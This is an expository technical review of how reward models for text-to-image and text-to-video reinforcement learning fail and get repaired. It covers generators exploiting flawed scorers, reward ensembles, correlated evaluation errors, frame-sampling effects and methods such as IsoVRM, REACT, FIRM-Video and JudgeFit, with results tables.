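### Faults that every reward misses

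Averaging several rewards reduces an error only if some of them don't share it. The most detailed evidence comes from image generation. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with different rewards. These included HPSv2, the CLIP-style preference scorer; Grounding DINO, which detects whether the requested objects are present; and ORM, a vision-language model trained to check whether an image matches its prompt.

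Each reward mainly improved measures similar to itself. Training on HPSv2 made images colourful and often oversaturated, and its scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Training on Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple pictures centred on the requested objects. The generator still produced misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head with all of these rewards.

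To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had judged that one image had such artifacts and the other did not. The table shows how some common scorers ranked the images.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Image with artifacts higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
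| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

Adding the HPSv2 and Grounding DINO scores together helped only partly, because HPSv2 performs close to chance at detecting the artifacts and Grounding DINO usually gives both images the same score. In the 143 pairs that Grounding DINO ties, HPSv2 alone determines which image scores higher. The combined reward gave steadier training and more balanced gains, but the images remained oversaturated.

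Hong and colleagues improved the ensemble further by adding a reward designed to detect artifacts. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average realism score for the smaller version of Janus-Pro rose from 0.481 to 0.577, but its aesthetic score fell from 0.596 to 0.521. A new reward is most useful when it detects something the others miss, even if it is no better than they are on average.

### Gains from imperfect rewards

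Flawed rewards can still improve a generator. When Li, He and colleagues trained Wan2.2-TI2V-5B with VideoReward, the generator's average score on VBench-2.0 rose from 47.3 to 49.0. The table shows some of the 18 measures included in that average.

| VBench-2.0 measure | Videos | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in spatial position | 69 | 27.5 | 47.8 |
| Diversity | 10 | 47.6 | 64.3 |
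| Human clothes | 191 | 91.7 | 97.8 |
| Human identity | 128 | 72.5 | 76.9 |
| Human anatomy | 264 | 84.2 | 86.7 |
| Plausible motion | 58 | 44.8 | 43.1 |
| Order of movements | 181 | 19.9 | 17.1 |
| Mechanics | 57 | 64.4 | 54.8 |
| Requested camera movement | 108 | 15.7 | 7.4 |

The gain depends on the top two rows, as the average of the other 16 measures falls by about 0.4 points. People in the videos looked better and more consistent after training, but several measures of motion and mechanics fell. Camera movement has the lowest score after training, with 8 of 108 clips following the instruction, down from 17 before training. That drop is only borderline significant, but it is consistent with the other declines in motion. Li, He and colleagues did not ask people to compare the trained generator with the untrained version, so it isn't clear whether viewers would consider it an improvement.

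Wang and colleagues achieved larger gains by changing how training uses the reward. Their method, TVRL, calculates how sensitive the score is to each region of the video and concentrates the update on the most sensitive regions. The table shows the change in HunyuanVideo-1.5's VBench-2.0 score from its starting value of 54.09, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Ordinary GRPO | TVRL |
|---|---|---|
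| VideoReward | +0.09 | +1.45 |
| VideoScore2 | +0.57 | +1.90 |
| UnifiedReward | +0.73 | +2.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.45 | +3.60 |

All four rewards raised the score, but by less than a point under ordinary GRPO. GRPO's results also depended on how the sampler added noise. With the Qwen reward and two other samplers, the score fell to 53.79 and 50.84, below that of the untrained generator. TVRL scored higher than ordinary GRPO with all three samplers, but with the weakest one it still ended below the untrained generator, at 53.52.

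The quality of the evaluator also mattered. TVRL scored 57.69 with the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as the evaluator and 56.02 with the four-billion-parameter version. With the smallest version, which has 0.8 billion parameters, it scored 51.85, below the generator's score before training. Randomly rearranging the sensitivity map also lowered the score below that starting point, to 53.70.

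In blind comparisons of how well videos matched their prompts, annotators preferred the best version of TVRL to the untrained generator in 31.3% of cases, preferred the untrained generator in 19.2%, and called the remaining 49.5% ties. They did not judge motion or visual quality separately.

These results come from 100 training steps, and longer training can undo a gain. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) tracked a generator's performance under several rewards and found that only its own reward, a frozen vision-language model, kept performance above the starting level throughout. Tuning on a single prompt with PickScore or VideoReward changed the style or distorted the video, which still matched the text poorly. Training on one prompt is an extreme case, but it shows what happens when the evaluator is very easy to exploit.

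The effect of a reward may also depend on how good the generator already is. Training with HPSv2 raised the realism score GPT-4o gave the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.355 to 0.452, but lowered the seven-billion-parameter version's score from 0.547 to 0.475. This would make sense if the reward model's biases matter more once large faults are rare. Two model sizes are too few to establish this, but the result is a reason not to assume that a reward will keep working on a better generator.

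### When the test resembles the reward

A rising test score is convincing only if the test doesn't repeat the reward's mistakes. Suppose a reward is the sum of true quality $q$ and an error $e$, and a test is the sum of the same quality and another error. If the two errors have the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$, the expected change in the test score is roughly

$$\Delta\text{test}\approx\Delta q+\rho\,\Delta e$$

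Suppose training raises the reward by 1 point, of which 0.4 comes from better quality and 0.6 from error. An independent test would rise by 0.4 points, a test with $\rho=0.5$ by 0.7, and a test that uses the reward model itself by the full point. Even if quality did not improve, the last two tests would still show gains.

Some of the results above come from such tests. Li, Liang and colleagues evaluated their three-reward experiment mainly with VideoReward's own heads, which they describe as in-domain. Only the LAION score comes from a different model, and it rose by at most 0.037. Even the LAION score would not be fully independent for a generator trained with HPSv3 as its reward, because HPSv3's training photographs were selected partly with the LAION predictor.

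A less obvious overlap occurs when the reward and the benchmark both use vision-language models. VBench-2.0 uses them for part of its scoring, and TVRL's best reward comes from one that answers questions about the video, so the two may make similar mistakes. But TVRL also gained 1.45 points with VideoReward, which learned from human comparisons, and annotators preferred its videos, so shared errors are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

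A different evaluator trained on different data is a better test than the reward used in training, but people can notice faults that neither model was designed to detect. In a useful human comparison, raters see videos made from new prompts by the generator before and after reward training. They judge appearance, motion and text alignment separately, because a single overall vote could favour a cleaner video that has lost its movement.

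### Frame rate and resolution in training

No published experiment appears to have trained the same generator with the same evaluator at different sampling rates or pixel budgets. The effects of these settings on the scores of fixed videos are well documented, but their effects on what a generator learns are still only inferred.

Some training methods do adjust for resolution. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) uses a motion reward that compares eight pairs of neighbouring frames, 1/15 of a second apart. It measures movement at the generator's own resolution against a threshold of

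$$\tau=\frac{6\min(H,W)}{256}$$

pixels, where $H$ and $W$ are the frame's height and width. The threshold is 11.25 pixels for a frame of 480 × 832 and about 9.4 for one of 400 × 640, so the same movement counts about equally at both sizes. But the formula doesn't include the time between frames, so at 30 frames per second it would demand twice the speed. The threshold also closely follows the one in VBench's dynamic degree, which would make that measure a poor independent test of the reward.

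Gains from training on small videos can carry over to larger ones. Li, Liang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 on frames of 240 × 416 pixels and tested it at 480 × 832, four times the area. Its VBench total rose with either Qwen2.5-VL-72B or VideoReward as the evaluator. Aesthetic quality, however, fell from 65.33 to 60.68 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and rose to 66.00 with VideoReward. Low resolution alone can't explain the drop, because both runs used the same frame size. A third run on full-size rollouts would be needed to tell whether the smaller frames contributed.

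A direct test would train two copies of one generator on the same prompts, with the judge sampling one copy's videos at two frames per second and the other's at eight. Repeating one run with a different random seed would show how much two generators differ by chance. If aliasing matters in training, the copy scored at two frames per second should keep more flicker and stutter between the sampled frames, and people watching the full videos should be able to see the difference.

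## Repairing the reward model

A team that finds a fault in its reward model can train the model on different comparisons, give it a different input or have it check videos for different defects. Most of these repairs make the model more accurate on the fault they address. They don't guarantee a better generator, because training will push the generator toward whatever the repaired model still wrongly rewards.

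### Pairs with a known answer

Human comparisons rarely isolate motion, because two independently generated clips differ in many other ways. Li, He and colleagues therefore trained reward models on pairs made with the eight IsoVRBench interventions, in which one clip is a damaged or weaker version of the other. They made 20,000 pairs per intervention, or 160,000 in total, without human labels. IsoVRM-Q2 started from the general model Qwen2-VL-2B, and IsoVRM-VR started from VideoReward, which had already learned from human comparisons. Both have the same size and design as VideoReward.

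| Test | Pairs | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | 1,000 | 60.8% | 84.9% | 89.5% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 20,997 | 73.2% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | 1,270 | 69.9% | 67.9% | 68.2% |
| VBench-2.0 | 11,029 | 56.3% | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 116 | 66.4% | 61.2% | 69.0% |

The first row counts ties as wrong, and the others leave them out.

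The shuffled clips came from new prompts, but both IsoVRM models had trained on exactly this kind of shuffling. Clips played backwards, or with one second missing, would be a harder test. Both models reach at least 99% on six of the eight interventions, including Frame Hold and Reduced Steps, where people gave the intended answer for 93% and only 84% of pairs respectively. The models therefore probably respond to traces that viewers miss or don't mind. In every training pair, the preferred clip is an untouched clip from the larger Wan2.2 model, so a model could get many pairs right just by recognising such clips.

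The benchmarks with human labels are better evidence. IsoVRM-Q2 was trained without human preferences, yet it comes within two points of VideoReward on VideoGen-RewardBench and GenAI-Bench and beats it by 3.8 points on VBench-2.0. Most of this accuracy doesn't depend on telling strong generators from weak ones. When Li, He and colleagues left out the three interventions that swap the generator, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.9 points on the three other benchmarks. The MJ-Bench-Video result is weak evidence because IsoVRM-VR leads by only three pairs.

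Learning to spot shuffled frames did not improve understanding of time more broadly. On TemporalBench, which tests whether a model can match videos to the right captions, VideoReward scored 21.3% and IsoVRM-VR scored 18.4%. This test uses the text-alignment score, not the motion score, so the result doesn't contradict the gain on shuffled clips.

### What the repaired reward taught a generator

Li, He and colleagues used each of the three models as the reward for 300 steps of GRPO on Wan2.2-TI2V-5B. Raters then compared the resulting generators in pairs on 80 new prompts, in three rounds. The generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 won 55.4% of its comparisons, compared with 51.2% for IsoVRM-VR and 43.3% for VideoReward.

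The head-to-head results against VideoReward's generator were 56.2% for IsoVRM-Q2 and 57.1% for IsoVRM-VR. Each rests on 240 votes, but the three rounds covered the same 80 prompts, so the votes aren't independent. Roughly adjusted for this, the margin of error is seven or eight points, so neither result quite rules out an even split. Agreement between rounds was also low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Carelessness probably wasn't the cause, because within a round, the three choices for a prompt contradicted one another (A over B, B over C, C over A) in only 2% of cases, compared with 25% for random choices. The raters apparently had consistent preferences that differed from round to round.

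On VBench-2.0, the generators scored 49.0 with VideoReward, 49.8 with IsoVRM-Q2 and 51.5 with IsoVRM-VR. Much of the improvement comes from one of the 18 measures, multi-view consistency, which rose from 33.4 with VideoReward to about 70 with both IsoVRM models. Without this measure, IsoVRM-Q2 loses its lead over VideoReward. IsoVRM-VR would still lead by 0.6 points, according to the table by Li, He and colleagues, and would fall behind only if diversity, which is based on ten results, were also removed. However, they write that removing multi-view consistency alone reverses IsoVRM-VR's lead.

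The motion results are disappointing for reward models built to detect motion faults.

| VBench-2.0 measure | Untrained | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of movements | 19.9 | 17.1 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Plausible motion | 44.8 | 43.1 | 37.9 | 41.4 |
| Mechanics | 64.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 55.3 |

Several of these drops could be due to chance, but nothing improved. A likely reason is that GRPO learns only from differences between rollouts. A generator rarely puts scenes in the wrong order, so detecting this fault seldom changes which rollout scores highest. Training pairs therefore need to contain faults that differ between rollouts.

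The choice of training clips may also explain the gains. Two of the interventions use Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, the generator in this experiment, to make the worse clip. So 40,000 training pairs trained the reward models to score this generator's clips below those of the larger Wan2.2 model, and GRPO may have pulled the smaller generator towards the larger one's style. That can be useful, but less so for a team whose generator is already the best of its family. VideoReward had no Wan clips in its training data, so the comparison also favours the new models. A run on an unrelated generator would show how much this matters.

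### Frame differences as a second input

More pairs did not solve the problem of short holds for Li, Gao and colleagues. After further training on held and frozen clips, their reward model for edited video still did no better than chance on hold-2 copies. They then gave the model the change between neighbouring frames as a separate input:

$$\Delta_t=\tanh(x_{t+1}-x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ holds the pixel values of frame $t$, and the tanh function keeps very large changes from dominating. In a hold-2 copy, every other difference is exactly zero. Near the start of its network, the model combines these differences with the visual features of both the source and edited videos, so nearly all its layers can use them. The subtraction has to come before any frame sampling, or aliasing could hide the repeated frames again.

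A model with this input could learn that more change is always better. To prevent this, Li, Gao and colleagues added "fake motion" clips, in which each frame is shifted by up to 6 pixels and rotated by up to 2 degrees at random. The full loss is

$$L=\lambda_1 L_{\text{held}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{jitter}}+\lambda_3 L_{\text{anchor}}$$

The first two terms are Bradley-Terry losses that train the model to score the original above held, frozen and jittered copies. The anchor keeps the model's scores for ordinary edits correlated with those of an unchanged copy of the starting model. The starting model was trained on about 7,700 edits, each rated by about six people, so the anchor ties the new model to human ratings only indirectly.

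Removing one part at a time caused a different failure in each case.

| Version | Original preferred to hold-2 | Original preferred to jitter | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without jittered clips | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The percentages seem to come from 30 videos, so the fall from 100% to 47% is a drop from 30 correct answers to 14. That is too large to be chance, but the anchor's effect on hold-2 is a difference of only four videos, which could be.

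The complete model also ranked the original above every altered copy for all 120 edits in the motion ladder test. It did nearly as well on types of damage it wasn't trained on, ranking the original higher in 91% of cases when the middle of the clip was frozen and in 95% when the clip was slowed to a fifth of its speed. The slowed clips contain no repeated frames, so the model has learned to detect more than exact duplicates. A simpler repair, which added a separate score for how well the edit's motion matched the source, reduced the capture rate only from 51% to 31%.

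Li, Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned two generators with the complete model as the reward. Motion changed by +1% on UniVideo and +9% on CogVideoX-2b, whereas other rewards had reduced it by up to 61% and 88%, respectively. This is the right kind of test, but it covers only about six clips on one generator and eight on the other, and motion would also have stayed the same if the training had done nothing. The CLIP score for how well the frames matched the text changed by 0.00 and +0.02, and nobody compared the edits from before and after training. Motion did not collapse in these runs, but they don't show that the reward improved the edits.

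The most likely new weakness is motion that is smooth but wrong. In their human study, Li, Gao and colleagues animated the first frame of each edit with motion taken from another video. People preferred the original in every vote, while the model's rankings matched theirs on 77% of these pairs, compared with 90% for hold-2 and 93% for hold-4. Flicker and grain may be another weakness, since both change pixels without moving anything and the jittered clips contain neither. Frame differences also shrink as the output frame rate rises, so a team should keep it constant across the clips it compares.

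### A motion score without colour

Removing an input can also repair a reward. When the LongCat team found that its motion reward favoured certain colours, it converted the videos to greyscale both for training the reward model and for scoring. The usual conversion computes a brightness for each pixel from its red, green and blue values:

$$Y=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$$

A red of (255, 0, 0) and a green of (0, 130, 0) both have a brightness of about 76. Two clips that differ only in which of these colours they use now get the same motion score, whatever the model has learned. Retraining on more balanced data could weaken a colour preference but not remove it.

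Greyscale input prevents the reward model from preferring one hue to another, but the model could still prefer light scenes to dark ones. Greyscale also hides a few real faults, such as a shirt that changes halfway through a clip from red to a green that converts to the same shade of grey. The other rewards in LongCat's training still used colour, so they could detect the changing shirt, but they could also reintroduce colour preferences.

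The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* supports the change with a validation curve. The reward model's loss on videos outside its training set began to rise later with greyscale than with colour, a sign that it overfitted less. The team used the greyscale reward alongside the other rewards in its GRPO run but published no run with a colour version, so it is unknown how much the repair helped the generator.

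### Searching for damaged frames

Some faults, such as a sixth finger or an arm that passes through a table, are visible in a single frame if the evaluator receives that frame. In *Thinking with Frames*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2026) built REACT, a seven-billion-parameter model that lists such faults in a frame and rates the frame from 1 to 5. They trained it on 15,000 pairs of frames in which annotators had drawn boxes around eight kinds of damage and chosen the less damaged frame in each pair.

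REACT chooses frames in two stages. It first scores half of its allotted frames, spaced evenly across the clip. If all of these look good, it takes the rest from the gaps between them. If some look bad, it takes the rest from near those frames. The clip's score is the average over both stages, so a damaged stretch counts for more than its share of the running time.

On 500 video pairs that people had judged for structural damage, REACT's accuracy was 81.3% excluding ties, compared with 70.1% for UnifiedReward and 55.1% for VideoReward. Without adaptive sampling in the second stage, REACT's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so most of its lead over UnifiedReward comes from that sampling. Wang, Liao and colleagues did not test the other evaluators with the same sampling method, which would be easy to do and might improve their accuracy.

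Adaptive sampling can't concentrate frames on a fault that the first stage missed completely. In a five-second clip at 16 frames per second, an allowance of two frames per second puts the first-stage frames about 16 frames apart. A hand that is deformed for three frames has roughly a one in five chance of appearing in one of them. If it doesn't, the remaining frames fill the gaps, and the overall chance of catching it is the same as with ordinary sampling at two frames per second. REACT also judges each frame alone, so it cannot detect flashes or objects that suddenly vanish, as Wang, Liao and colleagues acknowledge.

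REACT is too specialised to replace a general reward model. On VideoGen-RewardBench's visual-quality labels, it scores 53.8% without ties, against 74.6% for VideoReward. Wang, Liao and colleagues call this "slightly inferior", which understates a 21-point gap. REACT also flags about four in ten undamaged frames as damaged. Because motion blur is one of its eight faults, a generator could raise its REACT score by producing less motion.

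That did not happen in two fairly mild tests on Wan2.1-1.3B. Wang, Liao and colleagues used REACT to pick the best of five videos, and separately to label pairs for Flow-DPO training on 5,700 prompts. VBench's dynamic degree was 0.527 without REACT, 0.527 with selection and 0.536 after training. Training also raised imaging quality from 0.649 to 0.691, but UnifiedReward raised it almost as much, to 0.690. Neither metric shows whether the trained generator produced fewer extra fingers, the problem REACT was built to address.

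Averaging the two rewards gave the best VBench scores, but the subject consistency score looks odd. It reached 0.998, a value typical of nearly motionless clips, even though dynamic degree rose to 0.554. A team that wants to copy this combination should watch the videos first.

### Checking before scoring

A judge that gives one overall rating can overlook a missing object or a brief impossible movement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM-Video*, use several models to write a checklist for each video, answer every question on it and calculate the score from the answers. For instruction following, the questions come from the prompt. For physical coherence, a vision-language model that doesn't see the prompt first lists the objects and actions in the video, and a second model writes questions about each of them. If $c_t$ is the share of questions that object or action $t$ passes, the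 coherence score is

$$s=\frac{\sum_t \alpha_t c_t}{\sum_t \alpha_t}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is larger for more important items.

This procedure is too slow for scoring rollouts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore ran it once on 29,348 videos and used the results to train FIRM-Video-8B, which sees eight frames and writes an analysis and a score in one pass. On 250 videos with expert ratings from 1 to 5, the average error fell from 1.33 for the underlying Qwen3-VL-8B to 0.78, close to the 0.73 of the full procedure. The rank correlation with the experts, which matters more for GRPO, rose from 0.29 to 0.53 for coherence, from 0.60 to 0.69 for instruction following and from 0.34 to 0.51 for visual quality.

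The fast model no longer answers a checklist, so its written analysis can read like a careful inspection even though it did not perform one. Its eight frames are also as vulnerable to aliasing as any other scorer's. The benchmark may understate this problem, because the experts received those same eight frames along with the full video.

The coherence formula also has weaknesses. Suppose a clip shows a badly deformed dancer and one intact chair, weighted equally. If the dancer fails every question, the score is 0.5. Adding three more intact chairs raises it to 0.8 without improving the dancer. Giving the dancer a higher weight reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A still clip can score high even more easily, because it contains no actions that could fail. The instruction-following score should penalise the missing action if the prompt asked for one.

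FIRM-Video-8B has so far been used only to select videos, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that they have not yet optimised a generator with it. When it picked the best of eight videos from Wan2.1-1.3B, the VBench total was 82.36, compared with 80.40 for random picks and 81.70 for the best competing judge. For each VBench measure, however, they selected videos with whichever of the model's three scores was most relevant. Anyone training a generator has to combine the three scores into one reward without knowing which aspect will be tested later.

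### Criteria fitted to each judge

Two vision-language judges may detect different physical errors, so the same scoring criteria may not suit both. In *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe JudgeFit, which rewrites a judge's criteria without changing the judge itself. The judge first describes the errors it finds in 200 videos, and a language model groups these descriptions into a few criteria. The judge scores the videos on each criterion, and a regression predicts human ratings of physical plausibility from these scores. The language model then drops criteria that don't predict the ratings, merges those that overlap and rewrites unstable ones.

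Cao, Liu and colleagues tested 16 judges on 100 other videos. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.239 when every judge used the same four areas of physics as criteria, 0.274 when each used criteria from its own descriptions, and 0.315 after the rewriting. So nearly half of the gain came before the language model had used any human ratings. All 16 judges did better than with the fixed criteria, but because they shared the same 100 videos, this is weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be. The best judge reached 0.484 and the weakest 0.138.

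JudgeFit keeps a rewritten set of criteria if it increases

$$J=\rho_{\text{full}}+(\rho_{\text{full}}-\rho_{\text{mean}})$$

where $\rho_{\text{full}}$ is the correlation of the regression's prediction with the human ratings and $\rho_{\text{mean}}$ is the correlation obtained from the plain average of the criteria. The second term is there to favour criteria that measure different things. But it also means that $J$ rises when the plain average gets worse. With $\rho_{\text{full}}$ fixed at 0.40, lowering $\rho_{\text{mean}}$ from 0.35 to 0.20 raises $J$ from 0.45 to 0.60. A team that adopts these criteria therefore needs to keep the regression weights and not simply add up the scores.

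The method improves agreement partly by dropping criteria for things the judge can't detect. Only two of the 16 final sets of criteria mention buoyancy, and only two mention surface tension. If used as rewards, the 14 sets that omit buoyancy would have no explicit term for an object that should float but sinks, so a generator could get worse at showing buoyancy without penalty. A second judge with different criteria could cover some of the gaps.

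The number of scores required may also limit JudgeFit's use in training. The judges have four criteria each on average and score each criterion three times, so LongCat's 128,000 rollouts would need about 1.5 million scores. Cao, Liu and colleagues tested JudgeFit only on fixed videos, and the regression would also need new human ratings as the generator changed.

### Scoring before decoding

Latent reward models work on the generator's compressed representation without decoding it into pixels. For an 81-frame clip, they therefore receive all 21 time positions at full latent resolution, whereas VideoReward receives five. Skipping the decoder also saves memory when training passes gradients from the reward to the generator.

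A latent reward model avoids the losses from frame sampling and resizing, but others remain. It can detect a stutter among the four frames that share a latent position only if the compression preserves it, and it can't detect faults that the decoder or a later refiner adds. It can also directly score only generators that use the same autoencoder. Generators sometimes share autoencoders, which makes this less restrictive. LongCat-Video, for example, uses Wan2.1's autoencoder.

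Generators have been optimised against latent rewards, with mixed results. In *CoRe*, for example, the frozen latent reward rose while the generator lost much of its movement. Latent rewards may even be easier to exploit, because the reward model takes the generator's output directly as input. A small change in the latents can raise the score without corresponding to any natural change in the picture. Optimisation could, for instance, exploit the texture "fingerprints" that *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* found in clean latents. Scoring noisy latents hides these fingerprints, but presumably hides some fine defects too.

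### A reward that changes with the generator

A frozen reward model, whatever its input, gets less reliable as the generator's videos become less like those the reward model was trained on. SHIFT addresses this by training the reward model alongside the generator. In principle, the reward model can then train on each new exploit and learn to penalise it before it spreads.

Each source of new labels has a drawback. Human labels are slow to collect, and labels from another evaluator bring in that evaluator's errors. A team could avoid both problems by training the reward model to always score real footage above generated video, but the model might then learn to recognise camera noise or compression, and the generator would learn to imitate them. If the reward model changes too quickly, the generator may also lose earlier improvements as it adapts to the new rewards.

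GRPO can still work when the reward model changes, because it only compares rollouts scored by the same version. However, the training curve no longer reliably shows whether the videos are improving. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 may come from better videos or from a reward model that gives the same videos higher scores, and the curve can stay flat while the videos steadily improve. To tell these apart, a team has to score a fixed set of old videos with every new version of the reward model, and have people compare the generator's new videos with its earlier ones.
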